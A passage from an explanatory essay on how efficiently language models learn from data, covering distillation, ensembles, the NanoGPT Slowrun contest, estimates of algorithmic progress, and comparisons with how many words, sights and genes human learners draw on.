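Running an ensemble takes a lot of computing, but developers can train a single model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size without distillation. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and needed an eighth of the computing to run. Its training covered 33 billion tokens, over 160 times the amount of real text.

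More surprisingly, the method worked when the teacher was a single model of the same size. The teacher's loss was 3.71, but the student's was 3.44, about the limit for an ordinary model of unlimited size. All the information in the teacher's writing came from the original text or the training method. Kim and colleagues cite a theory in which the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns itself from a different random start, so it acts like a small ensemble. The student still needed the original text, since one trained only on the teacher's writing had a loss of 4.07, much worse than its teacher's.

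These results weaken the argument that saving data requires a model too large to use. A company could spend heavily on computing once, during training, and still sell a small model, as it can by over-training one.

Some of the 17.5-fold saving in the team's experiment with additional mathematical text reflects a poor setting in the baseline. The final version of the paper still reports the figure, but in an appendix and no longer in the abstract. On the 4 billion tokens, the standard procedure scored 30.6%. Smaller batches raised this to 34.5% and four passes to 35.8%, and the ensemble added the rest. The run on 73 billion tokens kept the large batches, so a better-tuned run on all that text would probably have beaten the ensemble. Still, the saving took little extra computing, since eight models that each make four passes over 4 billion tokens process 128 billion tokens in training, less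 than twice as many as the single run.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest, begun in February 2026, to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text. The unlimited track has a practical ceiling of 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, and other tracks allow eight chips for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours.

Q Labs started from the findings of Kim and colleagues, with a large model and weight decay of 1.6. It also used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the model can't rely on any one part. The first entry performed as well as a standard model would with about 2.4 times the data. By 19 March, Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, performed as well as a standard model would with ten times as many tokens.

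| Date in 2026 | Loss | Main change on the unlimited track | Approximate chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 3.402 | One model with 2.7 billion parameters | 6 |
| 27 February | 3.264 | Ensemble of eight | 54 |
| 7 March | 3.126 | Each model also learns from the previous one | 130 |
| 19 March | 3.045 | Larger models that reuse some layers several times | 700 |
| 23 April | 3.001 | More models and several changes to their design | 2,200 |

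At the price Q Labs gives for the first entry, about $12, the April record would have cost roughly $4,200.

Some of the progress needed little extra computing. On the one-hour track, contestants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, while training time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. That is about half of the improvement on the unlimited track, where chip-hours rose about 350-fold. It came from 19 small changes, such as reshuffling the text before each pass, averaging the parameters from different points in training, and having the model predict several tokens ahead. None lowered the loss by more than about 0.03. This record gives some support to the view that steady refinement will save data, though such changes may become harder to find.

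In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) improved on the contest's ensembles by training one or a few models for a long time and saving many copies along the way. Training a separate model for each member wastes computing, because each one has to learn the basics of language again. After saving each copy, they sharply raised the learning rate (the size of the updates) so that the model moved away from its current solution, then lowered it until the model settled on another. Each cycle took two passes over the text.

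The model also learned from the previously saved copy. At each position, its training target combined the actual next token with that copy's probabilities for all tokens, which indicate what other tokens were plausible. Finally, Mandal and colleagues chose each copy's weight in the average to minimize the loss on a small set of text kept out of training. Some copies that did poorly on their own received large weights because their predictions complemented those of the rest. The team describes this as a practical substitute for Solomonoff's weighting of programs by length.

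An ensemble of eight separately trained models reached a loss of 3.048 after 256 passes in total, a data saving of about 10-fold. The new method matched that loss after about 56 passes. It reached 3.003 (about 12-fold) after 256 passes and 2.987 (about 12.9-fold) after 960. Going from 256 to 960 passes took almost four times the computing for a small gain, so the method seems to be approaching its own limit.

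Repeating text also takes much more computing than training on fresh text. A model that makes 960 passes over 100 million tokens processes 96 billion tokens, but benefits only as much as it would from one pass over 1.29 billion fresh ones. For a model of the same size, the repeated passes take about 74 times as much computing as the single pass.

These multipliers are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17. Mandal and colleagues measure theirs against nanochat, a simple open training program that Q Labs describes as a one-pass baseline. If every baseline run made only one pass over the text, part of the 12.9-fold saving comes from repeating text, which Kim and colleagues' baseline already included. Contestants also choose their methods by the loss on the validation text, so the records probably look slightly better than they would on new text.

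Estimates of the data saving based on question accuracy are higher but less reliable. The 960-pass ensemble averaged 66.0% on three easy tests, which implies a 16-fold saving, while the ensemble of eight averaged 64.4%, which implies 12.2-fold. Each test has an error margin of about one percentage point. On one test, accuracy fell by half a point between 256 and 960 passes, which cut the estimated saving from 17-fold to under 15-fold.

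### Other ways to learn more from the same text

Ordinary language models always predict the next token from the ones before it, so each pass over a document trains them on the same predictions. A diffusion language model instead learns to restore randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so one document provides an enormous number of different prediction problems. To generate text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several steps.

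In 2025, Prabhudesai and colleagues and Ni and colleagues reported that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when text is scarce and training makes many passes over it. With plenty of fresh text, the ordinary model is better because it learns more from each unit of computing. Kim and colleagues object that neither team regularized its models strongly enough for so many passes. This could change the result because diffusion training hides random tokens, which is itself a form of regularization. With the usual weight decay, an ordinary model starts to memorize the text long before a diffusion model does, and the comparison may mostly measure that difference. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same text with the same amount of computing, using the best regularization for each.

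Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining uses the relations between documents as a source of information. Standard training treats related documents, such as a paper about an algorithm and a program that uses it, as separate. Here, developers search the collection for pairs of related documents and train a model to write the second given the first. The model then writes new documents from existing ones, and developers train on both the original and the new documents. All the information comes from the original collection, whereas text written by a stronger model would bring in knowledge from that model's own training data. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model and up to a trillion tokens of training, the method worked better than repeating the original text for the same amount of training. It achieved part of the gain that 20 times as much unique text would have brought. The method has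 been tested at a far larger scale than the ensembles, but the comparison leaves out the computing needed to find the pairs and write the documents.

A more unusual idea is to begin training on text-free patterns from cellular automata. Each sequence comes from a different rule, so the model can predict it only by working out the rule from the earlier part. This may teach the model a general habit of finding and applying patterns in its input, which it can later use on language. In early experiments with small models, some of this practice sped up later training on text and lowered the final loss somewhat. A program can generate unlimited patterns using only computing, but they contain no vocabulary or facts, which the model still has to learn from human writing.

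### Could laboratories save as much?

The data savings from these methods do not simply multiply, because the methods overlap. The sevenfold saving from unlimited size and the fivefold saving from ensembles both rely on more parameters, and the contest's ensembles already include strong regularization and repeated text. Diffusion models may gain from much the same protection against memorizing. The best combined result so far is a roughly 13-fold saving on 100 million tokens, compared with a simple baseline.

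No one knows whether this would hold for the trillions of tokens used to train leading models. Kim and colleagues' curves suggest a constant multiplier, but they cover at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Mandal and colleagues used only one amount of text, so their results don't show whether the multiplier grows or shrinks with more data. Q Labs calls this an open question.

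The amount of computing required is the more immediate obstacle. The models in *q0* have 18 parameters for every token of text, while Chinchilla has one for every 20 tokens. At 18 parameters per token, 15 trillion tokens would require models with 270 trillion parameters, and 256 passes would take about 6 × 10³⁰ operations, roughly 300,000 times as many as GPT-4's training. If the computing used for training kept growing fourfold each year, it would take about nine years to grow by that factor. A laboratory could use smaller models and fewer passes, but would probably save less data.

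The methods are already affordable for small datasets, such as advanced mathematics, a rare language or one company's records. Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment is the closest test of this use. Smaller batches, repetition and ensembles helped in that experiment, but weight decay did not.

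## How close models come to the best possible at a fixed size

Most of the data savings from repetition and ensembles depend on having more parameters. Companies usually want a small model that is cheap to run, so it also matters how good a model of a given size could become. Nobody knows this limit for human writing. The evidence comes from artificial problems with a known best answer, measurements of how much a parameter can store, and how quickly models have improved without growing.

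### Tests with a known best answer

In 2022, Garg and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems. Each problem had a hidden rule that multiplied 20 numbers by 20 weights and added up the results. The transformers were given several examples of inputs and outputs in their context, and had to work out the rule from these to predict the output for a new input. After training on many such problems, their error on new ones was close to that of least squares, the best possible method for this task.

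Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that a transformer trained on only a few rules behaved like a Bayes-optimal learner whose prior contained only those rules, so it did badly on any others. A transformer trained on enough rules began to solve new ones too, departing from the optimum for the rules it had trained on.

Later work describes this switch more precisely. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses four ideal predictors to account for how transformers behave. All four apply Bayes' rule, but they differ in whether their prior is limited to the training sources and whether they take into account which symbol follows which. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats a network's predictions as a weighted mixture of a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one. A formula with three fitted constants closely matched the weights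 across 11 training runs.

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) measures in bits how far small transformers fall short of the optimum. It uses random sources whose parts are related, so evidence about one part helps predict another. In one family, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values that change independently. A learner that knows this has to estimate 112 numbers, compared with 4,032 for one that treats the tokens as unrelated.

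Every sequence came from a new source, so the network could learn from training only what the sources had in common. The Bayes-optimal predictor is given the family of sources but not the particular source that produced each sequence. When the tokens had the same meanings in every sequence, a two-layer network's loss was at most 0.124 bits per token higher than this predictor's. Four-layer networks trained on the same number of sequences reduced that maximum gap to less than 0.05 bits per token.

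In a harder version, 16 tokens stood for pairs of values, but which token stood for which pair changed with every sequence, so the network had to infer the assignment each time from about 260 million possibilities.

| Predictor | Extra loss after 1,024 tokens, in bits per token |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer transformers | 0.040 |
| Bayesian, but ignoring the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.134 to 0.143 |

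The extra loss is the loss above that of a predictor that knows everything about the source. The two-layer networks did slightly worse than a method that ignores the pairs, so they probably had not learned to find the pairs. They may have been too small, or ordinary training may have missed parameters that would have worked. The eight-layer networks nearly reached the optimum, but they also trained on four times as many sequences, so their better result could come from their size, the extra training or both.

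A network that imitates an optimal learner also reproduces that learner's mistakes when the prior is wrong. Feder and Urbanke took networks that had learned one fixed set of token meanings and tested them on sequences with the meanings shuffled. At one setting, the two-layer network's loss was still 2.31 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, compared with 2.30 for the Bayes-optimal predictor. More text would hardly have helped, because both still predicted as if the pairs of independent values were in their original places.

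These tests measure how well a trained network uses its context, but not how few training sequences it could have learned from. Feder and Urbanke treat the two separately. They also caution that similar losses don't prove that the network carries out a Bayesian calculation internally. Still, networks with at most 26 million parameters learned from context nearly optimally, at least for up to 64 symbols and a precisely defined prior. Human language has far more symbols, and nobody can write down its prior.

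### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts, such as the details of invented people, and counted how many bits of fact the models could reproduce. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter, even after they rounded each parameter to 8 bits. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorizing. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

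A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter, so better training could increase storage at that precision by a factor of four or five at most. By this standard, current models are fairly close to the best possible for their size.

However, a model with a large capacity can still be slow to fill it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter only after each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, and with 100 appearances they stored about half as much.

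Capacity helps explain why different models need different training. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest of the first Llama 3 models could store about 3.6 gigabytes. That is 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, so it can retain little except regularities and often-repeated facts. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens, which gave it about 25 bits of capacity per token. This is roughly five times what is needed to record the text word for word, which fits their finding that such models need unusually strong weight decay.

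A model's ability also depends more on what it stores than on how much. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and takes up about 16 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would fill 4.5 million parameters. A procedure for multiplication needs far less space and also works for longer numbers. Two models could therefore both fill their capacity but differ enormously in ability, depending on how much of it holds general procedures.

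### Smaller models with the same scores

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) measures progress at a fixed size using capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's test scores, divided by the number the model actually has. A 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. In the published version of the paper, the highest density among models with public parameters doubled about every 3.5 months. That is almost 11-fold a year, enough for a model with 7 billion parameters to match one with about 75 billion from the year before.

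If that is even roughly right, earlier models were far from the best possible for their size, at least on those tests. But density can rise without more efficient learning. Over-training also raises it, because a smaller model can match a larger one by training on more text, which makes it less sample-efficient.

Over-training can explain only part of the trend. Under the corrected scaling law, a developer with unlimited text of the same kind could shrink a compute-optimal model about sevenfold without raising its loss. Density grew by more than that in a single year, so much of the rest presumably came from better algorithms, better data, learning from stronger models, or training that resembled the tests.

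### How fast the need for computing falls

Most estimates of progress measure how quickly the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that it fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of three- to fourfold a year, including one by Amodei. Estimates that cover more recent models tend to be higher.

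Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 models on a single scale of ability. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so no single test covers the whole period. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 tests by assuming that a score depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

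ability = k × ln(training computing) + b

where k is the benefit of more computing and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying the computing by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

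The weak point is k, because its estimated value depends on the model family. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold saving each year, while the Llama 3.1 models alone give a 20-fold saving, and Ho and colleagues do not know why the families differ. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no saving to a 50-fold saving each year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold reduction in compute each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. These figures measure how quickly developers cut the compute needed for an existing ability, which can be much faster than the rate at which they reach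 new ones. Later models may also score well because their developers prepared them for the tests.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that such lines are very unstable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computing. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the saving would be 244-million-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly saving in training computing | Range given |
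|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI's guess for the following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The estimates hardly disagree, because their ranges are so wide. We can fairly safely conclude that the computing needed falls several-fold a year, but little else.

None of these figures measures sample efficiency. If a sixfold saving came equally from smaller models and less text, the amount of text needed would fall about 2.4-fold a year. But the whole saving could also come from smaller models. Epoch AI describes one attempt to split the gains, which attributed most of them to needing less data, but the uncertainty was very large, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. The estimates therefore don't settle whether Patel is right to doubt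 that sample efficiency has improved much.

### Better algorithms or better data

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold reduction in the computing needed from 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the replacement of the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, they reduced it only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate reductions would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

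Gundlach and colleagues could explain more of the saving with larger runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and they extrapolate it to 77-fold at the scale of 2017. The benefits of the other improvements they scaled up did not grow in this way. For 2023, they can account for a 3,360-fold total saving. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Hoffmann and colleagues' a factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

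The extrapolation extends to training runs at least 100,000 times larger than any in the experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at large scale at only 10- to 50-fold. But the results at small scale do not depend on the extrapolation. With the same small amount of computing throughout, a decade of better algorithms would have brought a gain of less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for inventions the team didn't test. The change in advice on model size also saved computing by using more text per parameter, which made models less sample-efficient.

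If algorithms improved so slowly, better data may explain much of the measured progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few algorithmic changes in recent years had a massive impact. He names reinforcement learning with checkable answers as the main one, and thinks better data had a far larger effect than most other algorithmic changes.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel also argues that data must be the main source of progress. He cites an estimate that models with public parameters trail the best commercial ones by only four months. Competitors can collect a commercial model's answers and train on them, but they can't see its training tricks, so he reasons that catching up would be harder if data weren't the main source of progress. The argument is suggestive, but algorithms also spread through published papers and researchers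 who change employers.

An experiment on Patel's website, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tests the claim more directly. Developers published an open training recipe and a new public collection of text in each year from 2019 to 2025, according to the design quoted in OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, so the effects of better recipes and better text can be compared. In the experiment, most of the progress came from the text. But the experiment was relatively small, and the experimenters suggest larger runs to find out whether either kind of improvement matters more at scale. It also left out reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains of the last two years.

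This finding is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. The largest algorithmic gain on their list is the transformer, which dates from 2017, so an experiment that starts in 2019 misses it. They compared algorithms by their loss on web text, so they could not measure how much carefully chosen training data improves a model's answers to test questions.

Better data improves a model but not its learning algorithm. If engineers filter ten trillion tokens down to the most useful trillion, the same algorithm may reach the same score with a tenth of the text. The filtering, whether done by people or another model, is part of the work that Gu thinks an efficient learner would do itself.

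Distillation complicates the comparison further, because the usual figures leave out the teacher model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computing. That 3% excludes the computing used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore lets a small model come closer to the best possible for its size without reducing the total data and computing behind it.

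Distillation can't be the whole explanation either, since Ho and colleagues left distilled models out and still found fast progress. Epoch AI is not convinced by any of these explanations. At a tenfold gain each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is almost six years older, yet their designs are not that different. Epoch thinks that data matters, and so do inventions that help only at large scale. It also notes that models kept improving during a year in which training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data.

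Epoch AI considers rapid self-improvement by automated researchers less likely because past progress may have depended so much on ever larger training runs. Epoch AI does not rule it out, since better practice tasks might not need more computing power.

### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that there is room for better software to raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Developers could eventually get as much from their chips as today's methods would get from a trillion times as many.

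Forethought starts its estimate from the brain. It assumes that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ operations and that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, a figure it extrapolated in March 2025, before GPT-6 existed. If an operation were equally useful in both, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, which gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

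The comparison with the brain depends heavily on the assumed size of the training run. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used for GPT-4, it would have reached only about 3 × 10²⁷ by 2026, and the gap would be about 3.5 orders of magnitude instead of five. The comparison also assumes that a model trained with that much compute is roughly equal to a person, but it may be better or worse.

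The improvements beyond the brain are the weakest step in Forethought's calculation, because the numbers are largely guesses, some of them gathered by asking people with relevant expertise. The reasons for expecting improvements are sensible. People spend little of their lives on focused study, the material they study could be much better, and the brain has too little experience to make full use of its size. The brain also evolved under biological limits that engineers don't face. But the size of the improvements is uncertain. Forethought assigns a factor of 3 to 30 to fundamental improvements in the brain's learning algorithm, for example, though no known physical law rules out a factor of 300 or 3 million, and even a factor of 3 isn't guaranteed. Forethought presents the calculation as a rough research note.

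Several of these improvements give the learner more or better data, so the 12 orders of magnitude are not an estimate of how far sample efficiency could rise. A model trained with a trillionth of the computing also couldn't do everything a leading model does. A trillionth of 10²⁹ operations is 10¹⁷, enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on about 170 million tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could store 45 megabytes, far too little for all the facts that leading models can recall. It might still reason well if it could look facts up.

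## Whether the comparison with human learning is fair

Forethought's estimate starts from the brain, and Patel's million-fold gap is measured against people, so both depend on what counts as a person's training data. Critics point out that a count of words leaves out everything a child sees and touches, whatever evolution built in, and the size of the brain.

### Words heard and read

Nobody has recorded every word a person meets from birth to adulthood, so researchers extrapolate from samples. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts a rough upper limit on speech at a million words a month. That comes to 60 million words by age five and a little over 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week could reach about 400 million by twenty. Children who grow up around little speech may hear only 100,000 words a month, which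 gives 6 million words by five and roughly 30 million by twenty.

A common round figure is that a child encounters 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. This is probably too high, since recordings of the speech around younger children suggest only tens of millions. Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and estimates 200 million tokens by adulthood.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Patel puts the figure for leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions. The table compares each estimate with 15 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, counting a token as three quarters of a word.

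| Person | Words met | Model with 15 trillion tokens | Model with 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little speech | 6 million | 1.9 million times more | 12.5 million times more |
| Age 5, much speech | 60 million | 190,000 | 1.25 million |
| Age 12, round figure | 100 million | 110,000 | 750,000 |
| Adult, Patel's estimate | 150 million | 75,000 | 500,000 |
| Age 20, little speech, no reading | 30 million | 375,000 | 2.5 million |
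| Age 20, much speech and reading | 400 million | 28,000 | 190,000 |

Patel's "close to a million-fold" is therefore defensible, but the range of possible figures is very wide. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical gap at only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. The ratio also grows whenever developers add training text, which doesn't mean that models have become worse learners. Training sets grew almost 30-fold from Chinchilla to Llama 4 Scout, partly because developers over-train their models.

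The learners also end up with different abilities. A leading model can recall more about law, medicine and chemistry than any adult, but it can't do some things that most adults can. Frank adds that researchers usually test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with a lot of help. Language models were already better than people by 2022 at predicting the next token, which is the task the scaling law is based on. Patel compares a tenfold reduction in the data needed to reach the same loss with a human advantage in general competence. Those quantities are on different scales, so his conclusion that people are on another scaling curve needs support from tests that both people and models can take.

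### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM competition, held every year since 2023, removes the difference in the amount of text between models and people. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. Since 2025 the organizers have also limited the total number of words a model processes in training, counting repeats, to ten times those amounts. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), they explain that a child is unlikely to encounter the same text dozens of times, and that extra passes had favoured teams with more computing power.

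Even ten passes through the training data may be too many for a fair comparison, since a child hears each sentence once. The organizers had earlier argued that people keep learning from their memories, but Byrnes points out that someone replaying a memory pays little attention to the outside world, so replay takes the place of new experience.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares published results. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score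 close to 90%, and a group's combined answers reach 96%.

On this test, commercial models gain little from the trillions of extra words they are trained on. Charpentier and colleagues found that some competition models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Other parts of grammar are harder. To turn "the boy who is smiling is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Children learn to do this although they rarely hear sentences that rule out the simpler method of moving the first "is". Bazin and colleagues report that models do barely better than chance on such questions, and that training on 50 million words instead of 10 million makes little difference. By some estimates, children have nearly adult grammar at five, after hearing about 50 million words. The models tested used the older GPT-2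 design, which also does worse than GPT-BERT on BLiMP, so a better design might narrow the gap.

The clearest difference is in learning from context. A child can learn the rules of a new board game at school after hearing far less language than models seem to need to develop this ability. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing some of the competition's task-specific training with prompts that ask a question without worked examples, but concluded that models trained on so little text don't acquire robust in-context learning. They cite a finding that the internal mechanisms it requires develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 12 to 25 times as much language as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood.

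The organizers plan to hold the 2026 workshop in late October, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), so the latest results come from public leaderboards. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75% on 6 May. GPT-BERT scored higher, at 86%, but it competed in 2024, before the limit on repeated passes, and many 2026 entries may have arrived after May.

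*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading models on the 10-million-word track as of 8 September. Their BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%. On a test of physical common sense, they scored 36% to 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. On a test of keeping track of objects as someone moves them between containers, they scored 17% to 29%. Guessing would give 20% on the 2025 version of that test, which offered five answers. Yang and colleagues' own model, which they say an automated research system developed, had the highest average across all nine measures, but it led the best outside entry by only 0.45 points.

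These tests leave out much of what children learn. The models read text in which transcribers have already turned sound into separate words, whereas infants have to find the words in a stream of speech. Most of the tests ask a model to choose between sentences, which doesn't show that it could hold a conversation. Charpentier and colleagues describe one study of conversational norms, such as being relevant and saying neither too much nor too little. In that study, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

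The training text also differs from what a child hears. Only 58% of the standard collection is transcribed speech, and entrants may substitute their own texts. This difference seems to matter little, since GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did as well on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as evidence that models and children learn differently, because a model that learned as children do should benefit from the kind of speech children hear. But they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much simplified speech matters to children, some of whom hear very little of it.

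Frank suggests that children also benefit from taking part in conversations. In 2025 the competition let models learn from a larger model's feedback, but these models generally did worse than those trained on ordinary text. Such feedback is a poor approximation of conversation with a parent, who follows a child's gaze and names what the child is looking at.

### Sight and the other senses

A child usually hears the word "zebra" while looking at a zebra, and already knows about animals and stripes. A model trained only on text has to infer all of this from other words. In 2024, Yann LeCun tried to quantify this advantage by multiplying 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. The result is about 1,150 terabytes, 58 times the 20 terabytes needed to store 10 trillion tokens of text.

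The figure of 10 bytes a second for each fibre is too high. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second through about a million fibres, or 10 bits a second per fibre. Both eyes also see much the same scene, so the second may add only about a fifth more information. These corrections reduce the four-year-old's total to about 86 terabytes, roughly the 80 terabytes that 40 trillion tokens take up.

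By the age of 12, a child has received about 300 terabytes of data by the corrected count. If the model's training text can be compressed to 4 bits per token, it shrinks from 80 terabytes to 20, and the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model.

Whether this removes the gap depends on how much of the visual signal is new information. A child spends years looking at the same rooms and faces, and compressing the signal in each nerve fibre doesn't remove that repetition. At 4 bits per token, 300 terabytes would be 600 trillion tokens, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that all the senses together supply only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the true figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has had 1,000 times as much data as a person, whereas if it is 600 trillion, the person has had more than the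 model. A full count would also have to include the images that leading models learn from.

People born blind provide better evidence than either estimate. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. Yet blind and deafblind people are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer words than his 200 million tokens.

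If Byrnes's percentages are right, a blind child receives about 3 terabytes by the age of 12 and a deafblind child about 1.5, compared with 20 terabytes of compressed text for the model. The volume of visual data therefore can't be what makes people intelligent. A smaller amount of physical experience might still matter a great deal, because blind children can handle objects, move around, and feel or hear what happens when they act. They also learn about the visual world from sighted people's language, but models are trained on that kind of language too.

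Training small models on both pictures and text has so far not helped much. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that no team in the 2024 image-and-text track beat the organizers' own models, and neither did the only entry in 2025. Captioned photographs provide only a small part of what a child senses, and the organizers suspect that their image data held entrants back.

### What the genome can hold

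Brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years before humans used language. Some people therefore compare evolution to a model's main training phase, and a human lifetime to the much shorter training that follows.

The human genome is too small for that comparison to be literally true. Each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 750 megabytes in total, and only part of that concerns the brain. A model with 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 5 terabytes, nearly 7,000 times as much. The genome also has only about one bit for every 25,000 of the brain's connections, so it can't specify their individual strengths, most of which a person has to learn.

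But 750 megabytes is a lot compared with the language a person hears. At 4 bits per token, Patel's 200 million tokens contain about 100 megabytes. The genome could therefore supply useful assumptions about the world even though it can't contain a trained model. Frank describes one theory in which infants are born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, and another in which the brain's structure makes them learn about these quickly.

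Evolution may also have given people good rewards for learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested to Patel that inherited drives, such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for approval, direct what people learn. DeepMind's Agent57 had a simple form of curiosity, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which random actions rarely earn any points. This shows that curiosity helps with exploration, but not how much of people's efficiency comes from inherited rewards.

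If evolution mainly gave humans a good way of learning, the gap between humans and models remains even if we call evolution training data, because engineers would still have to find that way of learning or one equally good. Sutskever's argument from recent skills such as programming also suggests that evolution's main contribution may have been a way of learning.

### Counting synapses

The human brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses. Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters. If a synapse were equivalent to a parameter, the brain would be 15 times larger.

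A parameter may do more or less than a synapse. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text, while the brain needs separate synapses for different parts of the visual field, so one parameter may be equivalent to many synapses. Much of the brain also controls movement and the body. But a synapse is a small chemical system whose behaviour changes over time, so it may do more than a single stored number can.

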